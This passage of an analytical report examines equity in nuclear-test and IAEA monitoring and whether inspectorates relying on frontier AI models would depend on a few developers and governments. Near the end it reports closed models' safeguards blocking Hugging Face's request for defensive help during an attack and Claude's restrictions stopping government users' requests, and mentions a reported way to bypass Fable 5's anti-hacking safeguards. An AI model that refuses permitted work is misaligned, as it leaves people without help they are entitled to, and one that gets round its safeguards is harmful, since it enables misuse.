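The organisation pays to build and run most types of station. The exception is the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which supply extra data to help locate an event. For these, the organisation pays mainly for upgrades and for transmitting and authenticating data, and the host pays for routine operation and repairs. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes this as a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations do not belong to a larger network. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped to pay for such stations, and two in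 Indonesia resumed operation in 2025. The treaty does little to offset the heavier burden that an equal duty to maintain stations places on poor countries.

### From a tremor to an inspection request

Suppose the treaty is in force and the ground shakes under a mountain range in Kestria's larger neighbour. The neighbour blames a mine accident. Kestria has no satellites, but it has a national data centre with two analysts.

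The computers in Vienna produce automatic lists of events after two, six and twelve hours. According to CTBTO's *Data processing*, human analysts then correct the third list and issue a reviewed bulletin within four to six days. A further step screens out events that look natural or have an ordinary human cause, but it does not remove the tremor under the mountains. Kestria's analysts can examine the raw recordings in the meantime. If they cannot interpret them, they can ask the Vienna centre for an expert analysis, which is free for reasonable requests, but every other party can see the result.

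Kestria can also ask its neighbour for an explanation, which the neighbour must give within 48 hours. The treaty urges countries to try this first but does not insist on it. If Kestria is still suspicious, it can send an inspection request to the Executive Council, a body of 51 members, and to the organisation's Director-General. The deadlines, as set out in FAS's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a copy of the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, are short:

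| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours after receiving the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 6 hours | The Director-General passes it to the neighbour |
| 24 hours | All other parties receive it |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks | The neighbour explains the event |
| 96 hours after the council receives the request | The council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors reach the neighbour's point of entry |

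The request must state where and when the event happened, with margins of error, and include all the data the request is based on. If Kestria leaves something out, the Director-General must help it complete the request, which is useful for a country with few specialists.

Kestria must also draw the inspection area on a map, and the area cannot exceed 1,000 square kilometres. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that data from 22 stations narrowed the location of North Korea's first test, in 2006, to an area of 880 square kilometres. For the much larger test of 2017, data from 189 stations narrowed it to 109 square kilometres. If only a few stations recorded a small explosion, Kestria might have to guess where to send the inspectors.

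Approving an inspection takes 30 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An earlier draft required a simple majority, China wanted a higher threshold, and 30 was the compromise. No country has a veto. Africa has ten seats, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East eight, and the Middle East and South Asia seven. Together these regions have 34 votes, enough to approve an inspection without any from Europe or North America. Europe and North America have 17, too few to approve or block one. At least a third of each region's seats go to countries with relevant nuclear capabilities, judged partly by how many monitoring stations they host. But one seat in each region rotates in alphabetical order, so even Kestria would eventually get a seat.

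The inspection team has at most 40 people, and none may come from Kestria or its neighbour. The team starts with the least intrusive methods and needs another council vote before it can drill. The neighbour may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to buildings, but it then has to make every reasonable effort to show another way that it has complied. Inspectors need to work quickly because some evidence decays. Chinese experts pointed out during the negotiations that xenon-133, a gas that a nuclear explosion produces, would be undetectable after about two weeks.

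The neighbour gets 48 hours to comment on the draft report, and the Director-General must attach its comments to the final version that all parties receive. It can take the case to the International Court of Justice only if the other side agrees. If the council finds Kestria's request frivolous or abusive, it can suspend Kestria's right to request inspections. An honest mistake should not count as either, but a country with weak evidence may still hesitate to make a request, and countries without satellites will more often have weak evidence.

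### How much the data centre should explain

The free analysis that Kestria receives in this example was long disputed. The United States, the only country that had run a prototype data centre, wanted the Vienna centre to send governments a list of the events it detected and leave all interpretation to them. It argued that anything more would usurp their responsibility for judging compliance.

The non-aligned countries, which negotiated as the Group of 21, replied that most governments could not interpret so much data and would have no real part in decisions. The network records tens of thousands of events a year, nearly all of them earthquakes. The group asked the centre to at least identify the clearly natural events.

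Ralph Alewine, the diplomat responsible for settling the question, belonged to the American delegation. In February 1996 he circulated three options and presented the one closest to the American position as the cheapest. According to Johnson, other negotiators replied that it was the cheapest for the organisation but would be the most expensive for any country that wanted to take a full part, since each would have to pay for its own analysis. Germany then became the first Western ally to oppose the United States publicly on the issue. By April the chair of the talks had singled out the data centre's role as one of six open issues, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). In May the United States accepted a compromise under which the centre screens events by common criteria, applies a country's own criteria on request and gives technical help.

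The American concern had some merit. A secretariat that accused governments of cheating would soon lose the trust of some of them, and American officials had raised the same objection to France's satellite agency in 1979. But the secretariat could filter out earthquakes without accusing anyone. The compromise left governments to decide whether someone had cheated, and gave the weaker ones enough help to do so. Without it, Kestria would have had an equal right to the data, but its two analysts could not have used it.

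### The dispute over national technical means

The argument over national technical means was harder to settle. The United States had its own satellites and seismic stations and wanted the right to use their data when it requested an inspection. China, Pakistan and Iran were among the countries that objected. They considered this discriminatory, because only a few countries had such means and could accuse others on evidence that nobody else could check. They also feared that "national technical means" would be stretched to cover reports from spies.

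China proposed a more equal arrangement, in which all the members would pay for satellites as part of the network. It also wanted about 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Pakistan supported the satellites, but most delegations considered them far too expensive and thought the organisation could get what it needed from national and commercial ones. That would have left the organisation dependent on the satellites' owners, much as the first stage of France's plan would have done. China eventually dropped the demand.

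China may have had other reasons for making this demand. The Acronym Institute reported that China wanted to continue testing and so had an interest in preventing a treaty before 1996, and an expensive new demand can slow a negotiation. China also appealed to equality to protect its own test site at Lop Nor. When Russia asked in January 1996 for extra stations near the main test sites of the five nuclear powers, China refused any closer monitoring of Lop Nor on the ground that verification must be equal and non-discriminatory. Johnson objects that the five powers were better able than other countries to conduct and conceal a test, so watching all countries equally closely made little sense. The negotiators eventually moved a planned station in Kazakhstan nearer to the Chinese border, which did not require China's explicit agreement.

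Paragraph 5 of Article IV settled the main dispute. It says that no party "shall be precluded from using" information from national technical means, provided that it respects general principles of international law, including the sovereignty of states. Paragraph 37 lets a country base an inspection request on the network's data, on technical information from its own means, or on both. These provisions gave the United States what it most wanted, while the objectors got the reference to sovereignty and the word "technical", which they could read as excluding spies. When China signed, it declared that it opposed using espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. Iran declared that national technical means should play only a supplementary role and disappear as the network improved.

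This leaves the treaty unequal, because the United States can base an inspection request on a satellite picture and Kestria can't. The protocol reduces the advantage by requiring a request to include all the data it relies on. A government that wants to use a secret picture has to show it to the other parties, which intelligence agencies usually hate doing. The shared network may therefore matter more in practice than paragraph 37 suggests.

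### Who uses the data

Every country that signs the treaty is entitled to the monitoring data, but the right is of little use to a government that doesn't download any. In August 2025, CTBTO counted about 2,000 authorised users in 153 of the 187 countries that had signed by then. The other 34 had no access because a government has to open a secure account first. Probably fewer than 153 countries have a working national data centre, since running one takes staff as well as an account. CTBTO also notes that some countries with access make limited use of it.

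In 2022 the organisation started a programme called National Data Centres for All to close this gap. According to CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, the programme offers training and support to all signatories and equipment to the least developed countries. By the end of 2025, 13 countries had opened or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or revived a data centre, and 19 had received equipment. Somalia and Latvia set up centres in 2025, and the organisation installed systems in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, the Solomon Islands and Yemen. It also gives national centres free analysis software called "NDC in a box".

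These are good results for a small programme, but they measure what the organisation has delivered, not whether anyone in Yemen could tell a small test from an earthquake. The organisation is still assessing how the new centres use the data. CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* (2026) announces a meeting in Montevideo from 7 to 11 December 2026, where staff from national centres are to discuss the programme's progress and their own difficulties.

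The network is nearly complete. According to the CTBTO, 293 of the 321 stations were certified at the end of 2025, eight more were built but not yet certified, and work on 13 had not started. Of the 40 planned systems for detecting radioactive gases, 32 were in place and 26 were certified.

Keeping the stations running is now a bigger problem than building them. In 2024 the primary seismic stations delivered about 88 percent of their data and the hydroacoustic stations about 85 percent. The secretariat warns that it cannot keep using equipment past its useful life, yet the members have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms. Customs offices also cause delays, and only 42 of the 89 host countries have agreements in force that exempt the equipment from taxes and duties. Rich countries would lose least if the network decayed, because they have other ways to detect a test.

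### Machine learning in the analysis

The hardest task for the computers in Vienna is to work out which signals came from the same event, such as when stations in Norway and Australia each record a wave within half an hour of each other. In 2025 the members' technical working group approved a machine learning program called NET-VISA for this task. The program starts from probabilities, such as how often events occur in each region and how often each station misses a signal, and looks for the set of events that best explains all the recordings. Human analysts then correct its list, as they did with the older software.

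A program that rates earthquakes as more likely where they have happened before could give too little weight to an explosion in a quiet region. Kestria has several protections against this mistake. Analysts review the program's list, the raw recordings are available, and paragraph 14(k) entitles Kestria to ask how the program works. The working group also agreed that authorised users could see the program's uncorrected list, so a national centre can compare it with the corrected bulletin and see what the analysts changed. Few countries will do this often, but any of them can, and a competent centre that found a systematic error could tell the rest.

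The data centre depends on rich countries for some of its software. It is basing its new system for seismic and sound data on a program donated by the United States, and France and Norway have supplied other parts. Experts from 25 national centres have tested the American program's interface. This dependence is milder than the kind Kwet describes in cloud computing, because the centre holds the software, adapts it and could keep using it if the donor stopped supporting it. Improvements may still come slowly without the donors' engineers.

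### What the missing ratifications take away

The CTBTO can detect a suspicious event today, but it cannot send inspectors to investigate. The CTBTO states that a country can request an inspection only after the treaty enters into force. The Executive Council does not exist yet either, so Kestria cannot ask it to vote for an inspection. The organisation still trains for inspections. It has a roster of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors, and it held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Namibia agreed to host the third in 2026 after Sri Lanka withdrew.

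In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear device at Lop Nor in June 2020, which China denied. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. He later added that it had recorded two seismic events, which were too small for their cause to be clear from its data alone. Other countries could look at the same recordings, so they did not have to take the American account on trust. But they could not see all the American intelligence, and nobody could ask for an inspection under Article IV, which was written to resolve this kind of dispute.

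The United States, China and Russia are all among the countries holding up the treaty, and they lose less by the delay than Kestria does, because they have satellites and large intelligence services to fall back on. The four levels of access therefore look different on paper and in practice:

| Level | Under the treaty, once in force | For signatories in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good: all raw and processed data | Good, though some signatories do not use their right |
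| Tools | Good: shared funding and locally owned stations | Fair: some poor hosts struggle with upkeep |
| Analysis | Good: free screening, expert help and access to methods | Fair: the help exists, but many national centres are weak |
| Decision and recourse | Fair: equal votes and no veto, but no court without consent | Poor: no council and no inspections |

The charge of digital colonialism does not fit the monitoring network well. Foreign sensors collect data about Kestria, but Kestria gets the same data about everyone else, can examine the methods and can own a station. Equality was also easier to achieve here than it would be for most weapons, because seismologists were sharing earthquake records long before the treaty and a recording of a distant tremor reveals few military or commercial secrets. AI agreements modelled on the network would not have that advantage.

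## Commercial software and AI at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The nuclear test ban treaty entitles its members to ask how the data centre in Vienna processes their recordings. The IAEA gives its members no such right. It handles secrets, such as where a country keeps its uranium and what another country's spies believe about it. Since 2015 it has moved this material onto a new computer system, MOSAIC. Palantir, an American company that also works for the American and Israeli armed forces, reportedly supplied part of the software. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, critics claimed that an AI platform had produced the agency's findings against Iran and that the agency's data had reached Israel.

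### What MOSAIC is

MOSAIC is a collection of programs rather than a single AI model. In a May 2018 press release, the IAEA (2018) put its cost at €41 million and said 150 in-house professionals had developed more than 20 applications in three years. Much of their work is clerical. Inspectors use the applications to plan visits and file reports, and staff can open documents on screen that they once had to fetch from a filing room. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, by IAEA staff members Abazi and Coyne (2018), describes custom-developed software that replaced a 20-year-old mainframe, with controls on who may open which data and a secure channel for exchanges with states.

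The dispute is about one of the applications, the Collaborative Analysis Platform. The need for it goes back to 1991. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme that year, the agency concluded that it had to look for what states left out of their declarations as well as check what they included. Baute (2018), then the agency's director of information management, writes in the introduction to a *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* that published sources would have offered several clues to Iraq's secret work. The agency now combines what a state declares and what its own inspectors and instruments find with other information, including publications, satellite images and material from third parties. A history by the Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes many member states as "out of the loop" while the agency made this change, so some of the mistrust predates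 the software.

Suppose Kestria declares a research reactor and no work on enrichment. One of the agency's State Evaluation Groups has to judge whether that declaration is complete. *Data Fusion at Scale* (Claude, Coyne and Calle, 2017) says the platform brings together data from all the agency's safeguards systems and combines machine learning with tools that people operate. The group might find a paper by a Kestrian engineer on centrifuge rotors, a shipping record for special steel and a satellite image of a new building at the engineer's institute. It can then ask Kestria for an explanation or send inspectors. *Detection of undeclared nuclear material and activities using the Collaborative Analysis Platform* (Iancu, Wilson and colleagues) reports that groups can compare hundreds of millions of items with a state's declarations in this way. The agency used to collect tens of thousands of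 published items a year, but by 2018 it was collecting 140 million.

In *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* (2025), the journalist Kit Klarenberg, a harsh critic of the agency, cites its 2017 brochure to report that the money for MOSAIC came from the regular budget, a fund for major investments and extra contributions. He suggests that the United States paid for all of it, but the brochure does not support this, because all members pay into the regular budget. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the United States contributed about a quarter of that budget in 2022 ($105 million of roughly $418 million) and another $31 million in cash and help for safeguards. Klarenberg has a stronger case when he complains that the source and size of the extra contributions to MOSAIC are unclear.

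### Palantir's part

Most accounts of Palantir's role rest on one Bloomberg article, *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump*, published on 8 May 2018, the day President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Jonathan Tirone, citing officials and IAEA documents, reported that Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the inspectors, and that the resulting tool was at the "analytical core" of MOSAIC. The tool mapped ties between people, places and nuclear material, and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections, of which there had been 60 in Iran since 2016. Palantir declined to comment. An agency spokesman said the data-mining programme ran in "a secure environment" and within the existing legal framework, but neither confirmed nor denied the company's role.

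The agency's press release that month does not mention Palantir, and Iancu and colleagues describe the platform as the work of the agency's safeguards department. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since an organisation can buy a commercial product and have its own staff build an application on it. It seems most likely that Palantir supplied software for the Collaborative Analysis Platform and that the agency's staff built most of the rest of MOSAIC, but this conclusion depends heavily on Bloomberg's unnamed officials and unpublished documents.

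Later writers often confused Palantir's part of the platform with the whole. Mona Ali Khalil, a former senior legal officer at the agency, wrote in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that the IAEA had contracted Palantir in 2015 to modernise its safeguards technology in a $50 million project. Bloomberg had given that figure as the cost of the entire platform, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes revamp of IT system* converts the agency's €41 million to $48 million. Neither gives Palantir's share. The Ron Paul Institute, an American group opposed to foreign intervention, writes that MOSAIC helped cast suspicion on over 60 Iranian sites, which seems to misstate Bloomberg's figure of 60 inspections.

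Palantir's ties to the United States and Israel would make its role sensitive even if its software worked perfectly. The CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor, its co-founder Peter Thiel was close to Trump, and in January 2024 it announced a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry. Diplomats were already uneasy in 2018. Russia's envoy Vladimir Yermakov said the agency's growing powers were justified only if safeguards remained objective, depoliticised and clear to member states. The non-aligned countries said the agency's "integrity and credibility" were at stake, though they still supported it in 2026.

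### The accusations of June 2025

On 9 June 2025 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, presented his findings on Iran to the Board of Governors. According to UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*, he reported man-made uranium particles at three sites Iran had not declared, and a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He also complained that Iran had failed for years to explain the particles credibly. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

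Several writers then claimed that MOSAIC was behind the accusations. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) repeats the claim in the most detail. In its account, the platform flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June and indicated that Iran might be weeks from producing several weapons, which reportedly became the basis of Israel's intelligence. Byline Times also traces MOSAIC to an older system that Palantir had sold to Israel's army, whereas Bloomberg had traced the software to policing.

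The published findings do not fit this story. Inspectors collect particles by wiping surfaces and sending the samples to laboratories. Software might suggest which building to sample, but it cannot create the uranium found there. Grossi had announced the size of the stockpile on 9 June, so Israel did not need a secret alert to learn of it. In RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, the nuclear policy researcher Darya Dolzikova notes that the findings repeated concerns from many earlier reports, and that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. The agency had also reported "no credible indication" of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme in Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the Ron Paul Institute's claim that the system infers hostile intent.

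A more modest accusation, that the platform may influence where inspectors go and that somebody could feed it false information, is harder to dismiss. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had stolen 55,000 files and 183 compact discs about Iran's nuclear work from Tehran, and parties to the nuclear deal wanted the IAEA to vet them. Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, told Bloomberg that even a little false material could trigger a flurry of unnecessary inspections. Andreas Persbo, who ran the verification organisation Vertic, warned that a false assumption could leave analysts "convincing yourself that shadows are real".

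If someone planted a forged invoice for centrifuge parts, for example, the platform might link it to a Kestrian professor and then to the warehouse of the professor's brother. Inspectors would find only furniture there, but Kestria would have spent days answering questions about evidence it had never seen, and newspapers might have reported the visit. By contrast, the laboratories did find uranium in samples from the three Iranian sites.

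Iran's complaint about the Board is better founded than its complaint about the report. Dolzikova concedes that the claim of politicisation may have some merit against the Board, since the United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced the resolution and the vote was not unanimous. An earlier Board resolution had also requested the report, but all of these decisions were made by governments rather than by software.

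The accusation that data reached Israel rests on different evidence. Robinson's *The IAEA and OPCW* reports that as soon as the Board had acted, Iran accused the agency of sharing data with Israel. The Ron Paul Institute writes that Iran leaked documents on 12 June and claimed they showed Grossi passing MOSAIC's results to Israel. Klarenberg's *Palantir's shadow war on Iran*, reposted by Globeistan, describes files that Iran's intelligence ministry released and said were Israeli. The files reportedly show that the agency gave Israel the names of several Iranian nuclear scientists, who were later assassinated.

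These partisan accounts all depend on documents from the accusing government, and a ministry fighting a war with Israel had an obvious motive to discredit the agency. The documents could still be genuine, but a list of names would not show that anyone had taken it from MOSAIC or that Palantir was involved, since an official can pass on names in a conversation. Israel also had its own sources, as the theft of the archive shows. Iran does have some grounds for suspicion, because American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used a UN inspection body as cover to spy on Iraq.

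In early July Iran suspended all cooperation with the agency under a law that set conditions for resuming it, including respect for Iran's sovereignty, security for its facilities and scientists, and full recognition of its right to enrich uranium. According to RUSI's account, it is unclear who could give such assurances. None of these conditions requires an audit of MOSAIC or a different software supplier, either of which would have answered the complaint about data while leaving inspections in place. The demand for scientists' security does relate to the alleged leak, but the agency cannot prevent another country from assassinating them.

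### Grossi's reply

A reporter asked Grossi about Palantir in New York in October 2025. The reply attributed to him comes from Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-generated summary that carries a warning about errors. In it, Grossi rejects the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and describes AI as a way to filter and order information, while inspectors observe, cross-check the evidence and draw the conclusions. The written extracts from the press conference in UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025) do not include this exchange, though the UN keeps a 37-minute recording of the event. In the extracts, Grossi "vigorously" rejects an Iranian journalist's claim that an agency report had led to a war, and says the report contained nothing fundamentally different from what the agency had reported for many years.

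Later events support Grossi on the main point. If MOSAIC could produce findings without inspectors, the agency would still know a good deal about Iran. But in September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's programme for over a year. Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã* (2026) quotes Grossi on signs of movement at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that inspectors have never visited. The agency had no concrete information about what Iran was doing there. The Board has since referred Iran's case to the UN Security Council.

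But Grossi's reply, as summarised, addresses only who draws conclusions, not what Palantir supplies or who can see the data. It also makes sorting sound more harmless than it is. When 140 million items arrive in a year, people will read only a tiny fraction, and the software helps decide which. An article explaining that Kestria's centrifuges separate cream from milk could clear up a suspicion only if somebody sees it.

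### Present and planned uses of AI

In January 2025 the agency's safeguards department invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI. The workshop's summary report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2025), separates current uses of AI from possible ones. The last column below gives the likely consequences of a mistake, which the report does not assess.

| Task | Status in the report | If the AI gets it wrong |
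|---|---|---|
| Finding and ranking published information | In use | Analysts miss a clue or chase a false one |
| Reviewing surveillance footage | In use | Nobody notices that material has moved |
| Spotting unexpected movements with models that handle both images and text | To explore | The same, or many false alarms |
| Predicting faults in surveillance equipment | To explore | A camera fails and leaves a gap in the record |
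| Searching images and documents with questions in ordinary language | To explore | An analyst gets a plausible but wrong answer |
| Recommending safeguards conclusions | Excluded | A state faces an accusation that no person reached |

The volume of footage is an obvious reason to use AI to review it. Klarenberg quotes Yukiya Amano, Grossi's predecessor, as saying in 2018 that the agency's cameras in Iran alone took hundreds of thousands of images a day. Most of them would have shown no activity.

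The workshop report acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain fully how some models reach their results. It calls for rigorous validation of such systems and recommends considering smaller, more transparent models for tasks like classifying text. It also describes a method in which a language model retrieves documents and cites them in its answer. These citations could help an inspected state more than an explanation of the model would. If the agency can show Kestria the paper that raised a question, Kestria can answer the question without knowing why the software ranked the paper highly. But the agency may be unable to show Kestria a document that is another government's secret intelligence.

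The report has less on data protection. It lists information security among the limits on using AI for safeguards, recommends dealing with AI risks within the agency's wider security arrangements, and warns that AI agents could lead to unauthorised access or altered data. Smaller models would have an advantage here, because the agency could run them on its own computers. The report does not discuss what a software supplier might see, or what the agency should tell an inspected state about the tools it uses.

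The workshop report takes its firmest position on human judgement, stating that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions" and that people must check its output. Part of its argument, that AI only generates patterns from data and does not reason, has dated badly. A better justification for the rule is that a government accused of breaking a treaty can question an inspector about the evidence and hold the agency's leadership responsible. This would be true even if the software became more accurate than the inspectors. But a rule about conclusions does not help when the software wrongly ranks material too low for anyone to read. The agency could check for such errors by having analysts read a random sample of low-ranked items, and it could publish the error rate without revealing anything about a particular country.

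### Misuse, detection and a change of supplier

Nobody has publicly shown that Palantir or an agency official used MOSAIC to pass data to Israel, though the published evidence does not rule it out. The agency's 2018 press release describes an "autonomous IT environment" for confidential safeguards information, which suggests that the data stay on the agency's own system. That would be safer than the cloud services that Kwet criticises, but a supplier's engineers may still need access for repairs, and an update can introduce a hidden weakness. Records of who opened which files might settle part of the question, and the Board could ask an auditor acceptable to both Iran and the Western members to examine them.

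Iran could hardly have used its rights under the safeguards agreement to discover a leak. The standard agreement entitles a state to learn the results of inspections and the agency's conclusions from them, but not to examine the software or see who has read its file. A state may also object to individual inspectors before they come, so Iran could refuse to admit a particular American inspector, but it had no say over an American company whose software might help analyse everything the inspectors collected. That gap would matter to Kestria as well, even if nobody had misused the system. Requiring the agency to name its main software suppliers, and to tell states whether those suppliers can access their data, would narrow the gap with little loss of secrecy.

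Members also differ in how much they can learn about the tools by helping to make them. The IAEA's 2018 research and development plan lists 21 countries and the European Commission as running support programmes for safeguards. The group extends beyond the West to include China, Russia, Brazil and Argentina, but South Africa is the only African country on the list and Iran is absent. The workshop on AI relied on money from Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The IAEA's safeguards department acknowledges in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* that the regular budget pays for inspections while improvements depend increasingly on voluntary contributions. Donors can therefore influence which tools the agency gets, even though all members share the cost of using them.

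Whether the agency could drop Palantir depends mainly on a contract that it has not published. Its own staff built much of MOSAIC, so it would not have to replace the whole system. The Collaborative Analysis Platform would be the hardest part to move, because it draws on all the other safeguards systems and analysts have organised years of work around it. In 2018, Bloomberg put the platform's holdings at about 400 million digital objects. The cost of switching depends on whether the agency can export those records with the links between them, and whether it may keep using the software after a contract ends. The agency kept its previous mainframe technology for 20 years, so it may keep its current software for a long time.

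## AI models as inspectors: would a few developers control them?

The IAEA could probably replace Palantir's software in the end, because many companies sell tools for searching documents. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come from far fewer companies. If inspectors relied on these models to interpret photographs and files, the companies might end up deciding what the inspectors noticed. The argument has four steps:

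1. Good monitoring needs frontier models.
2. Few companies make them.
3. A maker can withhold its model, alter it or bias it.
4. Users cannot easily tell when a maker has altered or biased a model.

The argument's conclusion is that a few developers would control monitoring. Events in 2026 support most of its claims about developers and show that governments can use the same power. Its claim that monitoring needs frontier models is much weaker.

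### How far behind the alternatives are

In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the research group Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with a Google model close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). All three companies are American, and their best models are closed, which means customers can send them questions but cannot obtain their weights, or trained parameters.

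An inspectorate that disliked this arrangement could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

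Three months may understate the lag for an inspectorate. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which their own government might be able to use. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months where the test data are public and eight to ten months where they are private. A treaty body's photographs and files would also be private, so the longer figure could be the better guide.

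In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag frontier models by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. The two estimates used different tests, so they don't show that the gap is widening again.

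Open-weight models also come from a small group of companies. The analyst firm RedMonk found in September that nearly all the largest and best of these models were Chinese, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. An inspectorate could avoid relying on three American companies only by relying on a few Chinese ones or accepting a weaker model. But this dependence would be milder, because nobody can take back a model the inspectorate has already downloaded.

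### Which monitoring tasks need the frontier

Much monitoring doesn't need a frontier model. The test ban's data centre sorts its signals with a specialised program, and the IAEA's workshop on AI recommended considering smaller models for classifying text. Comparing this month's photographs of a missile base with last month's is a similarly narrow job. A launch site takes many months to build, so a program three months out of date should still spot it in time. RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough for the work, and judges that open-weight models were good enough for general use by July 2026 at the latest. An inspectorate would have to set its own standard, probably a higher one.

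Frontier models help more when analysts have to connect scattered evidence. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* summarises a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which found that open-weight models nearly matched closed ones in coding and general knowledge. Closed models still led in reasoning, finding facts in very long texts, and complex tasks that a model carries out by itself. An analyst who wants to link a paper on centrifuge rotors to a shipping record and a new building needs help with all three.

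Access to frontier models matters most when the inspected state also uses AI. A government forging two years of invoices for an imaginary dairy could have a frontier model write them, and an inspectorate with a weaker model might miss the inconsistencies. A better language model would help little in hiding launchers under netting, but it could help a state tamper with monitoring equipment. If the state's model finds a flaw in a sensor's software six months before the inspectors' model does, the state has six months to exploit it.

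So the argument's first step is false for most work with images, plausible for large collections of documents, and probably true for cybersecurity.

### Withholding a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the concern was a way to bypass the safeguards that stop people using Fable 5 for hacking. It disabled both models for all customers. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

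The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A few days earlier it had let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers".

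Suppose the secretariat of Kestria's missile treaty had used Fable 5 to sort its photographs. Nearly all of its staff would be foreign nationals under American law, so the sorting would have stopped that evening and resumed almost three weeks later. The secretariat could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, but only if it had already tested one for the job. A cheating state that knew about the gap could have moved launchers during it.

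Anthropic opposed the order, so this is better evidence of a government's control over monitoring than of a developer's. Developers also choose to withhold models themselves. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that, before the order, Anthropic had limited its strongest cybersecurity model to about 200 organisations, including the US government.

A model's safeguards can also block inspectors' work even when the model is available. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, it asked closed frontier models for help and their safeguards blocked the request, according to @IT. Hugging Face then defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Nuclear inspectors could easily meet the same obstacle, because a question about whether certain parts would make a working centrifuge looks much the same from an inspector as from a bomb-maker. A developer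 could relax the safeguards for inspectors, but the inspectorate would then depend on the developer's continued goodwill.

China may soon have a similar power over the main alternative. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the weights and unpublished core technology of leading models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers any model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by late October, but four had reached the size threshold. Companies must already register such exports while the rules are in draft.

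The draft is less strict on open-weight models than it sounds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. An inspectorate could keep the models it had already downloaded, but its next upgrade might depend on a licence from Beijing.

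### Altering a model

The US military has itself treated a developer's influence over its model as a danger. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld one such designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view, noting that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

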